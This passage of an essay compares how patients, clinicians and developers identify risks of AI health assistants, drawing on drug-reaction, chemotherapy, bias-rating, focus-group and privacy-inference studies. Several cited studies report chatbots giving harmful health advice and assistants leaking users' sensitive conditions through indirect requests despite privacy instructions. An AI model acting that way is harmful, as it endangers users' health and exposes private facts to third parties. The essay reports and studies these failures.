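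Avery and colleagues then looked for statistical signals, which are pairs of a drug and a reaction that appear together more often than expected from the rest of the database. Professionals' reports produced 1,939 signals, 48% of them for serious reactions. Patients' reports produced 649, of which 28.5% were for serious reactions. In both groups, about 15% of the signals were new, meaning that the drug's official product information did not list the reaction.

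Combining the reports produced 508 signals that neither group's reports had produced alone, but 186 of the professionals' signals disappeared. For serious reactions not listed in the product information, the combined data produced 47 signals, but eight from the professionals' data were lost. On these numbers, adding patients' reports was worth losing those signals. A company that added every user's worry to its analysts' list could similarly overlook a few important threats, especially if it ranked threats by how many people mentioned them.

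In other drug studies, estimates of what professionals miss vary widely. *The Importance of Direct Patient Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* cites a review in which 11% to 35% of the reactions that patients reported were absent from professionals' voluntary reports, and 5.6% to 66% were absent from medical records. A range that wide suggests that the setting and method matter a great deal.

### Symptoms during chemotherapy

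Cancer trials come closer to a fair comparison, because patients and doctors report on the same person at about the same time. *Concordance between clinician-reported toxicities and patient-reported symptom severity* (Filis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used data on 1,566 women in a trial of two chemotherapy schedules. Doctors graded side effects before each round of treatment, and the women filled in questionnaires midway through chemotherapy and at the end. The study compared doctors' and patients' reports of six symptoms: diarrhoea, nausea, vomiting, sore mouth, pain and fatigue.

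Agreement between doctors and patients was poor even on whether a woman had a symptom, with kappa between 0.03 and 0.35. Doctors missed many symptoms. Among women on the standard schedule, 149 reported diarrhoea at the end of treatment that their doctor had not recorded, while doctors recorded it for 48 women who did not report it. The largest gap was for sore mouths, partly because the questionnaire asked women about a dry mouth instead.

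Filis and colleagues write that symptoms reported only by patients were consistently more common than symptoms reported only by doctors, but their table has three exceptions among its 24 comparisons. Midway through the standard schedule, only the doctor reported nausea for 182 women, and only the patient reported it for 98. The other two exceptions were vomiting at the same point and pain at the end.

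The timing of the questions may explain the results for nausea and vomiting. The questionnaire asked about the past week, while doctors recorded side effects from the whole round of treatment, which lasted three weeks on the standard schedule. Di Maio, Gallo and colleagues (2015), in *Symptomatic Toxicities Experienced During Anticancer Treatment*, point out that nausea and vomiting usually come in the first days after a dose. A woman who had last been sick two weeks earlier could truthfully answer no, even though her doctor had correctly recorded the symptom. Asking the two groups slightly different questions can therefore make a finding look unique to one group when it isn't.

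Di Maio and colleagues' three trials, with 1,090 patients, had the same mismatch, but doctors still failed to record nausea for 41% of the patients who reported it and loss of appetite for 74%. Even when patients said they had lost their appetite "very much", doctors did not record half of the cases. Cancer itself can cause loss of appetite, so some doctors may have noticed it but decided that the treatment was not the cause.

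In *Symptom Monitoring in Ovarian Cancer Patients Treated with PARP Inhibitors* (2026), doctors missed 13% of the vomiting that patients reported and 70% of the joint pain. This partly supports the idea that doctors miss whatever they can't see, and Filis and colleagues make a similar argument. But doctors also missed 57% of rashes, which are usually visible, so professionals evidently don't always look for or write down the problems they are able to see.

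### Applying the estimate to the three studies

The table applies the two-source estimate to one result from each study. The overlap for the hospital patients is approximate because it comes from the kappa and the rounded percentages.

| What the researchers counted | Patients only | Both sources | Professionals or records only | Two-source estimate of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients with an adverse event | About 176 | About 54 | About 56 | About 470 of 998 |
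| Pairs of a drug and a suspected reaction | 12,226 | 4,340 | 24,435 | About 110,000 |
| Women with pain midway through standard chemotherapy | 153 | 71 | 108 | About 565 of 697 |

The hospital estimate would mean that 47% of patients had an adverse event, compared with about 29% identified by at least one source. The estimate is very uncertain and could be anywhere from 39% to 85%, using the ends of the published confidence interval for kappa. It is probably too high to the extent that each source had access to different events, such as those that began at home. It also counts patients rather than events, so an interview and a record could both show that a patient was harmed while referring to different events.

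The drug estimate is hardly meaningful. Many suspected reactions are not caused by the drug, and when one patient reports such a coincidence, a professional reporting on someone else will seldom list the same reaction. These false reports lengthen both lists without adding much to the overlap, which inflates the estimate. In a study of health assistants, the judges would therefore have to remove invalid threats before anyone used the formula.

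The pain estimate is wrong as a count of current pain. It implies that about 233 women were in pain although neither they nor their doctors reported any. Doctors may have missed pain that some of the women had earlier in the round of treatment, but a woman who says she has had no pain in the past week is normally right. The formula treats her answer as a failure to detect pain. Similarly, if users leave a threat off their list, they may have overlooked it or considered it and decided that it would not hurt them. Researchers could tell the difference by showing both groups the combined list afterwards and asking about the entries they had left out.

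## Patients, clinicians and developers compared on AI in health

With no direct comparison of patients, clinicians and developers on the same AI health assistant, the closest evidence comes from two studies of AI in health. In one, doctors, health equity specialists and members of the public assessed the same answers for bias. In the other, health professionals and people with direct experience of a health problem discussed the risks of chatbots in separate groups. Most other studies asked only one group, and a few observed people using a chatbot without asking them about risks.

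### An audit of two predictive tools

Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI*, ran workshops in which 17 people without AI expertise audited two systems, neither of which is a chatbot. NHS Scotland uses the first, SPARRA, to predict which patients are likely to need hospital treatment in the next year. The second, the School Attachment Monitor, is a prototype that analyses the speech of children aged 5 to 9 to help psychologists and psychiatrists understand the bond between a child and a caregiver.

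The participants were patient representatives, teachers and parents, who might use one of the tools or be affected by its decisions. The researchers asked them to identify each tool's possible impacts, work out how to measure them, and suggest how software could support an audit.

Participants found the first task easy. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues report that participants named impacts missing from current taxonomies of AI risks and harms. Fringi adds, in the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026), that the tools' developers did not seem to have thought of some of the problems.

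This is encouraging for the users' view, but "did not seem to" is the researchers' impression, because no developers did the same task. A threat's absence from a taxonomy is also weaker evidence than it seems, because trained people also name threats that standard lists omit, as Wuyts's privacy specialists did.

Participants found measurement much harder. They felt daunted and struggled to suggest measures on their own, though they responded well to step-by-step prompts and examples of measures others had used. This difficulty could determine whether a developer acts on a finding. A marking criterion like HealthBench's can cover a dangerous answer, but it is harder to write one for Ruth's mother feeling betrayed, so developers could easily leave a harm like hers out of the test plan even after it was raised in the workshop.

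Participants also objected to parts of the audit. The researchers had started with risks and harms, but participants wanted to record benefits too. They felt constrained by having to pass or fail each aspect of a system and asked for a third option. For example, a high SPARRA score might bring a patient earlier care but also frighten them, and neither "pass" nor "fail" describes that well.

The School Attachment Monitor analyses children's speech, but the group included no children. Parents and teachers had to speak for them, as Ruth would have to speak for her mother.

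### Three groups rate the same answers

EquityMedQA consists of seven sets of medical questions designed to provoke biased answers from AI models. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, used it to test Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google, which employed most of the researchers. The 2023 model is several generations old, so its error rates mean little now, but the differences in how people judged its answers are still informative.

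The three groups of raters were 11 physicians, 9 health equity experts and 262 US consumers. The equity experts came from fields such as social work, epidemiology and public health, and five of them also had medical training. The consumers had no professional training in medicine or health equity, and a survey company recruited them to match the US population by age and ethnicity.

All three groups rated answers to 240 questions, of which 140 were ordinary medical questions and 100 came from a deliberately provocative set that includes "how can i learn to detect breast cancer in gay men". Raters said whether each answer contained significant bias, minor bias or none. They could choose from six listed kinds of bias, such as stereotyping or failing to challenge a prejudiced question, and add others.

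The table covers the 238 answers that all three groups rated. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa, and shows how far raters agreed on whether an answer was biased at all.

| Group | Share of all ratings that reported bias | Share of answers that a majority called biased | Agreement within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 8% | 1.7% | 0.09 |
| Health equity experts | 22% | 8.0% | 0.12 |
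| Consumers | 43% | 21.0% | 0.02 |

Consumers reported 12 times as much bias as physicians, but this difference is hard to interpret because agreement within each group was very poor. Among consumers it was close to zero, so knowing that one consumer had called an answer biased barely helped predict whether another would.

Chance could have produced most of the majorities. If raters had assigned the labels "minor" and "significant" at random, at their group's overall rates, and two out of three had to choose the same label to form a majority, majorities would have rated about 1% of answers biased among physicians, 7% among equity experts and 24% among consumers. These figures are close to the real ones. The study is therefore good evidence that consumers were more willing to call an answer biased, but it gives little reason to think they could identify which answers were biased.

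Agreement can be low even when people rate carefully, because two people of different ages could each apply a consistent standard and still disagree about most answers. Consumers aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings, and those aged 65 or over in 22%, the same rate as the equity experts. Black consumers reported bias in 59% of ratings and white consumers in 37%, a difference that remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age and gender.

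Standpoint theory could explain the second gap, since people who experience racism have more reason to notice it. It explains the first less well, because older people use more health care and also face prejudice, yet they reported the least bias. Younger people may use the word "bias" more broadly.

Pfohl and colleagues had no independent way to establish which answers were biased. They suggest that consumers may have brought a wider range of perspectives, but may also have reported bias out of caution when a question needed expertise they lacked. For instance, someone who does not know that a disease is more common in one ethnic group could mistake an accurate mention of ethnicity for a stereotype. A doctor would recognise the fact, but might be too used to hearing about ethnicity to notice when it was irrelevant.

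Equity experts and physicians also differed, with equity experts reporting bias nearly three times as often on the mixed set. On the EquityMedQA questions the rates were similar, at 13% for equity experts and 14% for physicians. What experts find therefore depends on which experts an organiser invites and what they review. A lack of lived experience cannot explain the whole gap between physicians and consumers on the mixed set, since professional training in health equity seems to have closed part of it.

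Most experts also missed a bias that specialists had already documented. In a smaller test, Med-PaLM 2 repeated the misconception that Black people have thicker skin than white people, and only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts marked the answer as biased. If each expert has a 20% chance of noticing such an error, three experts will all miss it about half the time, and a majority of them will catch it only about one time in ten. A majority vote is a bad rule for finding threats because it discards any threat that only one person noticed. It would be better to keep every report and have someone check it.

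The consumers each rated three answers in a median of 13 minutes, or roughly four minutes per answer. The physicians each rated a median of 344 answers and spent a median of about one minute on each. Fatigue could explain some of the physicians' silence.

The consumers had no part in deciding what counted as a harm. Nine equity specialists from a standing research group helped write the rating form, and five physicians commented on it, before any consumer saw it. The form covered only bias in the text of an answer. A consumer who worried about who else might read that answer could say so only in a comment box.

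### Health professionals and people with direct experience

In *It's a conversation, not a quiz*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) held focus groups with ten US health professionals and ten members of the public, whom they call "experiencers", about using chatbots for information on vaccines, opioid addiction and partner violence. They asked both groups an open question, which makes their study closer to threat modelling. The professionals included nurses, social workers and public health staff. Seven of the experiencers had lived with addiction or abuse, and the three in the vaccine group had looked for information about vaccines.

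The two kinds of participants met separately in 90-minute online sessions. They first discussed how they found or shared health information. The researchers then explained how chatbots work, warned that the answers can sound human without being accurate, and played recordings of ChatGPT and Google's AI Overview answering questions adapted from Reddit. Finally, participants listed possible bad consequences for individuals, relationships, communities and society.

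The researchers combined the results into a taxonomy of 11 risks but did not count how many people in each group raised each one. The quotations do show who voiced particular concerns.

| Subject | A health professional's concern | An experiencer's concern |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive partners | The partner may be monitoring the phone, or be a listed contact in the health system | The partner could use the chatbot's answer as an argument for staying |
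| Privacy | Courts could obtain records and use them against people who take drugs | A company might store what people type and resell it |
| Getting help | Many clients would not know how to phrase a good question | Feeling heard by a chatbot could make it easier to stay in a bad situation |
| Doctors | A practitioner could be liable for a chatbot's bad advice | Patients could no longer tell whether a doctor's opinion came from ChatGPT |
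| Support services | The chatbot may not know that many shelters refuse pets | Funding for in-person advocates could fall |
| Misinformation | Anyone could produce huge amounts of it quickly | A hostile group could deliberately feed a model false claims about abuse |

A person in one column may well have thought of something listed in the other, so the findings are not strictly unique to either column. Some concerns did overlap. For example, a man who had experienced opioid addiction agreed with the professionals that most people would not know what to type.

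The row on abusive partners only partly fits the prediction that users would do best there. A social worker with 18 years' experience raised the risk of a monitored phone. She checks with clients in person whether a technology is safe before she uses it with them. The users' view credits this knowledge of setting and adversary to users, but she described it as part of her job. Her account supports Toole's and Tilton's view that outsiders can learn this, although a security engineer who had never met a survivor might not have known to ask.

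One of the recorded questions was whether a "toxic" partner could be nice for a long time, and the chatbot replied that such relationships can change if both partners are equally committed. Both groups criticised the answer for failing to recognise possible abuse. One survivor also identified a different kind of threat, calling the answer "just a cudgel" that an abuser could use against someone who needs to leave.

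An analyst working through LINDDUN would probably not list this threat, because no data leaks and the abuser only has to repeat what the chatbot wrote. The closest match in Slupska and Tanczer's model is gaslighting, but that involves misusing a device's functions rather than repeating a product's ordinary advice. A clinician checking the answer for accuracy might object that it was incomplete and still not consider that an abuser could read it aloud.

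The professionals did better than the experiencers at judging an answer the researchers showed them about the benefits of taking opioids for long-term pain. The answer praised the relief opioids bring and did not adequately explain the risks. One expert said it was perhaps the most positive description she had ever seen in material on the subject. None of the experiencers objected to it, which surprised the researchers.

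The experiencers' opioid sessions had only four participants, one of them interviewed alone after others dropped out. The question was about benefits, so some participants may have thought the answer was a fair reply. Still, the result matches the prediction that clinicians are better at spotting calm but wrong advice. It also suggests that direct experience of a danger does not always help people recognise a misleading description of it.

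Experiencers were more positive about chatbots in general and talked more about the benefits, such as free information for people without health insurance and help for people who find it exhausting to talk to others. Some trusted the technology for poor reasons. One thought ChatGPT's answers should be mostly valid because so much work had gone into it, and another had avoided correcting a chatbot because she did not want to hurt its feelings.

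### Lived experience of mental illness

In *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) surveyed 283 people with lived experience of mental health problems and held workshops with experts who also had lived experience. They used the results to build a taxonomy of psychological risks, which covers 19 AI behaviours, 21 psychological harms and 15 features of a person's situation that affect the outcome.

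Many lists of AI risks describe what a model might output, such as toxic or false text. Chandra and colleagues connect the output to the person who receives it, because a reply that one user finds merely blunt could badly hurt another who is in crisis. A tester who sees only the reply cannot tell the two cases apart. Usman and Zappala's structure for human-centred threat models starts with context for much the same reason.

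The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of these harms clinicians or developers would have named. It does show that people can describe harms that build up in their own minds. Steenstra and colleagues doubted that expert red teamers could find such harms.

*AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Yoo et al., 2025) reports on hour-long interviews with 17 people with lived experience of depression. During the interviews, participants used Zenny, a chatbot the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers offered up to four scenarios: setting goals, telling a trusted person about depression, leaving the house regularly, and changing therapists when treatment is not working. Participants could skip a scenario that did not apply to them or ask Zenny a question of their own.

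The researchers based the scenarios on coping strategies that other people with depression had described. They did not ask participants to type in their own histories, because this could have been distressing. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant that participants had less at stake personally and little reason to wonder who would later read their questions.

From the chats and interviews, the researchers identified five things that participants valued: information, emotional support, personalisation, privacy and help in a crisis. They then worked out what harms a chatbot could cause in relation to each value, so the researchers, rather than the participants, did much of the threat modelling. Personalisation and privacy can easily conflict, because an assistant has to know and remember more about someone to give them more personal answers.

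The participants were much more excited about mental health chatbots than earlier researchers had been, a contrast that Yoo and colleagues call stark. This and the experiencers' positive attitudes in Zhou's study count against a simple version of the "reason to care" mechanism. People who would suffer from a bad chatbot often also have the most to gain from a good one. Someone who cannot afford a therapist may have weighed the risk and accepted it, or may not want to look at it too closely, and readers could not tell which from a list of threats.

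Yoo and colleagues also cite a study by Khoo and colleagues that did compare users' privacy concerns with those of experts. The experts focused on technical matters such as encryption and password strength. Users were more worried about HIPAA violations and about companies exploiting them.

This is close to what we would expect from both views. The users' list was more than a weaker version of the experts' list, because even good encryption does not stop a company from exploiting data it holds legitimately. With most consumer health assistants, a company could do what these users feared without violating HIPAA.

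### What people complain about without being asked

Researchers can also study what users say to each other. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, analysed 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots and model families, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The discussions took place between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2025, in 51 communities devoted to AI or to general subjects such as news and science, none of them specifically about health.

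An AI model picked out the risks that users described and sorted them into the seven categories of a NIST framework for AI. It agreed with human coders on 87% of a sample of 200. Unreliable performance was the most common complaint. Users associated GPT more with safety and fairness, Gemini with privacy, and Claude with security.

Users described the less common risks, including privacy, mostly as trade-offs they made for a useful tool. They more often described unfairness as a harm they had experienced personally. Li and colleagues conclude that users report different risks from those in research on the systems themselves.

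These users raised their concerns unprompted, so no workshop leader could have suggested them. Without prompts, however, they could report only problems they could see, such as a wrong answer on the screen, and not hidden inferences. The low share for privacy therefore does not show that privacy harms are rare, or that users would fail to name them if asked.

The seven categories came from NIST, and a harm that fitted none of them still had to go into one, much as EquityMedQA's consumers had to describe their concerns as bias. The researchers reduced this problem by also grouping the users' more detailed descriptions without NIST's categories.

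Some surveys give users even less room to raise their own concerns. In *LLMs for health* (2026), participants rated their agreement with ten statements about chatbot risks, such as the risk of leaking private information. The researchers derived all ten from a published taxonomy. Such a survey can show which known risks worry people most, and whether the worry changes with the sensitivity of the subject. It can't produce a unique finding, because participants can't add risks to the list.

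### Watching people use a chatbot

Doctors who review a chatbot's answers often have to guess how patients will read them. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), 15 physicians rated chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The paper's examples of bad answers show how much guessing this involves. One answer recommends salty broth during an illness, advice that could harm a week-old baby if a parent followed it. Another fails to warn a person with alcoholism that withdrawal can be dangerous. A third is very long and puts a critical fact at the end, where the patient is unlikely to see it.

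These are good guesses, and they show again that clinicians can think about the setting of use. But the only way to find out whether patients stop reading before the end is to watch them.

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK, reported in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). Each participant read a medical scenario and had to say what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever source they liked, such as a search engine.

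When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models did no better than the control group, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and choosing the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%.

The transcripts help explain the gap. Many participants gave the model only part of the information in the scenario. The models also mentioned relevant conditions more often than participants included them in their final answers. In one case, two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

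The person sent to the dark room could not have reported this failure, because the advice would have seemed plausible and they had no second conversation to compare it with. An expert who tested the model with the full scenario would probably have missed it too. Researchers found it only because they had many people try the same task and then read what those people typed. The trial also found that conversations with simulated patients did not predict how real people fared, which is a problem for methods such as Steenstra's that replace patients with software.

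The three models date from 2024, so current assistants may ask better follow-up questions. The participants were also acting out someone else's illness. A person in real pain might describe it more fully, or be too frightened to describe it well.

Real conversations allow observation on a larger scale. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examines health conversations that people in four countries of the Global South had with ChatGPT. The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from another company, as the judge. For each ChatGPT reply, the judge received up to five turns of the conversation and scored how likely the reply was to cause harm, how severe that harm could be, and whether the reply had adequate safeguards.

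One researcher then read 100 sampled conversations from each country and found a specific failure in all 128 that the judge had labelled high-risk. This suggests that the judge raised few false alarms, although a second reader might have disagreed with some of the labels. The check did not cover dangerous replies that the judge had passed as safe.

Researchers learn different things from watching users than from asking them questions. If they watched Ruth ask whether ovarian cancer runs in families, they might notice that she left out her mother's age at diagnosis, which could change the answer. Ruth would be unlikely to mention this in a workshop because she did not know that it mattered. But the transcript would not show whether her son was reading over her shoulder or whether her mother had asked her to keep the diagnosis private, so researchers would have to ask her.

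Transcripts also leave out people who are too afraid to type anything. Researchers learned of the domestic worker's hesitation over a Covid test only because they asked her. Watching real conversations also intrudes on users' privacy, because a person or some software has to read what they wrote about their health.

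## Sensitive inference and disclosure to third parties

Supporters of users and supporters of analysts agree that analysts should be better at finding sensitive inferences, but disagree about who will spot a disclosure to a partner or employer. Both harms happen in steps, and hardly anyone can see them all. Two cases from Ruth's household show these gaps. In one, her watch data and a question about nausea suggest that she is pregnant. In the other, her son learns of his grandmother's cancer from the tablet.

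| Step | The pregnancy | The oncologist's letter | Who can see this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth gives data | Her watch sends heart rate and sleep, and she asks about nausea | She uploads the letter | Ruth, though she may forget about the watch |
| Software combines data | The assistant uses the watch data and the question together | The assistant stores the diagnosis for later chats | The provider, and Ruth if she looks through the stored memories |
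| Someone or something draws a conclusion | The assistant treats Ruth as probably pregnant | Her son realises that his grandmother is ill | The provider in the case of the pregnancy, her son in the case of the letter |
| The conclusion reaches someone | Her son sees a list of pregnancy-safe meals | Her son tells another relative | The household, unless the recipient is a distant company or a court |

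Ruth sees the data that goes into the software. If it discloses its conclusion to someone she knows, she has a good chance of finding out, because her son, for example, might mention it. Staff at the provider can inspect what the software does with the data before then, but they cannot tell who is holding the tablet.

### What language models can work out

Staab, Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2023) showed in *Beyond Memorization* that general-purpose language models could infer personal details from ordinary writing. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles and labelled eight attributes by hand, including age, location, income and relationship status. They then asked nine models to guess these attributes from the comments. Accuracy reached about 85% for the first guess and 95% within three guesses.

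In one example, GPT-4 inferred that a writer was in Melbourne from a complaint about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers use there. Software that removes names and places did not prevent such inferences, because it left in local phrases and other clues that the models used.

A person with enough time could have made many of the same guesses. Labelling the profiles took the researchers about 112 hours, and they estimate that the models did it 240 times faster at a hundredth of the cost. An employer or insurer that would be unlikely to pay someone to read years of an applicant's posts might pay for software to do it.

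The 85% figure measures agreement with careful human readers, because the researchers never learned who the Reddit users were. None of the eight attributes concerned health. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to an AI health assistant in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*. They built 240 fictional people from answers to a national US health survey. One AI model played each person in a chat about feeling low, with instructions to treat personal information as private, and another played the chatbot. A model that saw only the conversation then guessed 21 facts about the person.

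On average, the model recovered 33% of each profile with its first guesses and 41% within three guesses. All but one of the conversations revealed at least one of six sensitive facts about mental health. Keeping the chat short would not have helped much, since length explained only about 4% of the variation in how many facts the model could guess.

The researchers checked their simulated conversations against transcripts of real counselling sessions. Both kinds revealed about nine facts each, but the simulated people talked much more about their symptoms, while real clients more often unintentionally revealed who they were. A rough correction is to multiply how often a fact comes up in real sessions by how often the model guessed it correctly in the simulated ones.

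| Fact | Comes up in simulated chats | Comes up in real sessions | First guess correct | Exposed in simulated chats | Exposed at the real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How severe the depression is | 86% | 27% | 73% | 63% | 20% |
| Age | 47% | 88% | 87% | 41% | 76% |
| Sex | 25% | 86% | 100% | 25% | 86% |

The correction assumes that the model would guess equally well from real speech, and people may talk differently to a counsellor than to a chatbot. It still suggests that the simulation overstates what a chat reveals about someone's illness and understates what it reveals about their identity. This is not reassuring, because a few identifying details can be enough to find a person. Staab and colleagues cite an estimate that location, gender and date of birth are enough to uniquely identify half the US population.

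### Conclusions that other people draw

An assistant can also reveal a secret without stating it. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that remember facts about a user and answer messages on the user's behalf. In one of their examples, the assistant books a work trip for someone with diabetes and asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies. The travel coordinator can infer the diabetes from these requests.

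The researchers created 950 test cases from ten fictional users, ten sensitive attributes such as pregnancy and insomnia, and ten routine tasks. They counted a leak only when the assistant could have completed the task without revealing anything. A second AI model then read each reply and guessed what it showed about the user. Some guesses would be right by luck, so the researchers repeated the test with the sensitive facts removed from the assistant's memory and subtracted the result:

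leakage = correct guesses when the memory holds the secret − correct guesses when it does not

When instructed to protect privacy, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol never named the secret, but its replies leaked it in 25% of test cases. Anthropic's Sonnet-5.5 and Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash each leaked it in 16%. Without the instruction, GPT-6.1-Sol named the secret in 10% of cases and leaked it in 41%. The leak rates are high partly because the reader had three guesses for each of five replies, and one correct guess counted as a leak. But a real colleague may know things about the user that make guessing easier.

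OpenAI says ChatGPT runs a check before sharing connected health data through another app. A check that looked only for the names of illnesses would allow a request for a fridge, even if the recipient could infer an illness from it.

Researchers found these leaks by running models on hundreds of cases where they already knew the answer, which nobody can do in a single conversation. But unlike with the Reddit guesses, the user could read the evidence. If Ruth saw a draft asking her employer's travel desk for an aisle seat, pasteurised cheese and a room near the toilets, she could probably guess what the travel desk would infer. She would also know whether the person who works there can keep a secret. So users may be good at catching these leaks if they see each message before it goes out, though Huang and colleagues did not test this.

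### Whether people can tell what a model will infer

Users are poor at predicting what a language model will infer from a text. In *Beyond PII*, an earlier study by the same lead researcher, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 US adults short texts that each revealed one of eight attributes to a language model. The participants rated how likely a model was to infer each attribute. They identified the right one 48% of the time, compared with the 40% expected from random answers.

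Participants did best with location, at 67%, and worst with occupation, at 21%. One text said that turning 30 was fine because "folks respected me driving them around more", and the model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. People who used chatbots every day did no better than people who rarely used them, so using a product does not seem to teach this skill.

When a workshop pools everyone's answers, a long list of suspected inferences is weak evidence that the participants understand inference. If each of five people has a 48% chance of naming the right attribute, at least one of them will name it 96% of the time, but five people guessing at random would do so 92% of the time. Both groups would also name many attributes that the model could not infer.

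The participants also tried to rewrite the texts so that the model could no longer guess. They succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 50% for ChatGPT. In a sample of the rewrites, the most common approach was paraphrasing, which usually failed. Being vaguer worked better. One participant stopped the model from guessing by changing the ghost of a monarch in a Munich palace to "an executed man" at a local ghost spot.

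These tests were somewhat unfair to users because the texts were synthetic and concerned strangers, so participants could not draw on knowledge of their own lives. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) instead showed 18 regular ChatGPT users inferences drawn from their own chat histories. Their software displayed each inference next to the messages it came from.

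Participants judged 77% of the 215 inferences they rated to be accurate, but many had not expected them. Fifteen of the 18 participants were troubled by how the system could have known something. One read that she might be socially isolated and said, "Oh, my God, it knows". She had typed every message herself but had not expected the conclusion. Ruth similarly knows about her watch and her nausea but has not connected the two.

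The participants were very good at explaining the errors. In one case, the software had taken a detail from a job advertisement a participant had pasted in and attributed it to them. In other cases, the information came from someone else using the same account. Ruth's assistant could make both mistakes, by concluding from the oncologist's letter that Ruth has cancer or from her son's questions that she has acne. An analyst reading the stored profile would have no reason to doubt either conclusion.

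The inferences came from the researchers' own software, and OpenAI may not draw the same ones. The participants were also mostly young and familiar with AI, so the inferences probably surprised them less than they would surprise most people.

### What people mention in a short survey

The broadest evidence against users as threat modellers comes from *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 960 US adults. Each person read one of 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso. Some read only the situation, such as cooking for a friend with a nut allergy, and described something that could go wrong. The others also read what went wrong and described a possible consequence.

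When people had to name a failure themselves, 28% of their answers were about poor output and 27% were about invented information. Very few mentioned problems with how developers collect or use data. Li and colleagues conclude that people notice the failures they experience directly but are often unaware of those that begin in design and development. Complaints on Reddit follow a similar pattern, with unreliable performance the most common.

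This fits the prediction that users miss upstream failures, but the survey was a weak test of what they can find. The median participant finished it in 7 minutes and 16 seconds, and participants were asked to name only one failure. Someone who thought first of the assistant giving a wrong answer and second of a data leak would have reported only the wrong answer. Workshop participants have an hour or more and can react to what other people say.

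The scenarios gave little help either. In one, Waso suggests a trip because the user has not been on one for months. The user has not mentioned this recently, so many people would wonder what else Waso remembers. But the people who had to name a failure read only that they were asking for ideas for a long weekend.

None of the scenarios involved a person's medical records. The data category was broader than privacy and included complaints that companies had stolen other people's work to train their models. Non-users of generative AI raised data concerns more often than users did. If that holds for health assistants, a workshop that recruits only current users will miss some of the people most likely to mention data, because their worries have kept them from using the product.

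### Mistaken beliefs about the law and the data

Longer interviews show that people do think about who might obtain their information, but often misunderstand how others could obtain it. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 US adults who used general chatbots for mental health support. They left the word "privacy" out of the recruitment material to avoid attracting people already worried about it.

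Seven participants wrongly believed that HIPAA or similar rules protected their conversations. One reasoned that a chatbot with access to so much research must also have access to the relevant laws. Another remembered signing a confidentiality form with a therapist and assumed that the ChatGPT terms she had clicked through contained something similar. Seventeen had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used what they typed, and 13 said they never read privacy policies.

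The mistake about HIPAA can lead users to overlook a real threat. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, quotes a warning that opponents in a civil case could subpoena data from ChatGPT with far fewer procedural hurdles than they would face for medical records held by a provider.

However, 13 of the 21 participants feared that employers, insurers or other third parties would get hold of their chats, while only five focused on hackers. Several imagined someone drawing conclusions from the chats and refusing them a job or a loan. So they had a rough idea of both sensitive inference and third-party disclosure, even though they could not have traced how their data would reach those parties. The interviewers had already asked about risks, which may explain why these participants did better than respondents to Li and colleagues' survey.

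Ten participants tried to protect themselves, mostly by leaving out names and other identifying details. One, who was herself between 65 and 74, asked the chatbot to treat her problems as those of "a 65-year-old woman in a book". This would keep her name out of a leaked transcript, but a model that can infer Melbourne from a mention of a hook turn could still infer a good deal about her without it.

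Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, found similar confusion in interviews with 19 chatbot users. Some misunderstood how the system produced its answers, and most did not know they could stop OpenAI from using their conversations for training. The researchers also examined 200 real ChatGPT conversations and found that users disclosed personal information about themselves and about other people, who were not there to object. ChatGPT sometimes asked for more details, and some users gradually revealed more in response.

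### A patient who found a leak

Affected people sometimes discover a technical route to disclosure themselves. Andrea Downing carries a BRCA mutation, an inherited change that greatly increases the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. In 2018 she was helping to run a closed Facebook group for women with these mutations. She began to look into the group's privacy just after news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users.

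As CNBC reported that July, she found that a browser extension made for marketers could download the names of the group's thousands of members and details such as where they worked. She took this to Fred Trotter, a health data specialist, who helped her investigate and report it. Facebook soon stopped outsiders from viewing the member lists of closed groups, but disputed that the lists had been a privacy loophole.

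The group existed for women with BRCA mutations, so a name on the list revealed a probable genetic risk without anyone stealing a medical record or guessing from a person's posts. US law forbids health insurers and employers from using genetic information against people, but the ban does not cover life insurance. A member would immediately see why an insurer might want the list, while an engineer who thought of it as an ordinary membership list might miss this.

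This is probably the best case for involving affected users, and it fits two of the suggested mechanisms well, since Downing knew the setting and had a strong reason to care. But she did not learn how the extension worked from living with the mutation. It took a news story to make her suspicious, and she needed a specialist's help. The case is also famous because she succeeded. Thousands of other women in the group had the same reason to care, and there is no record of how many of them had wondered about the list.

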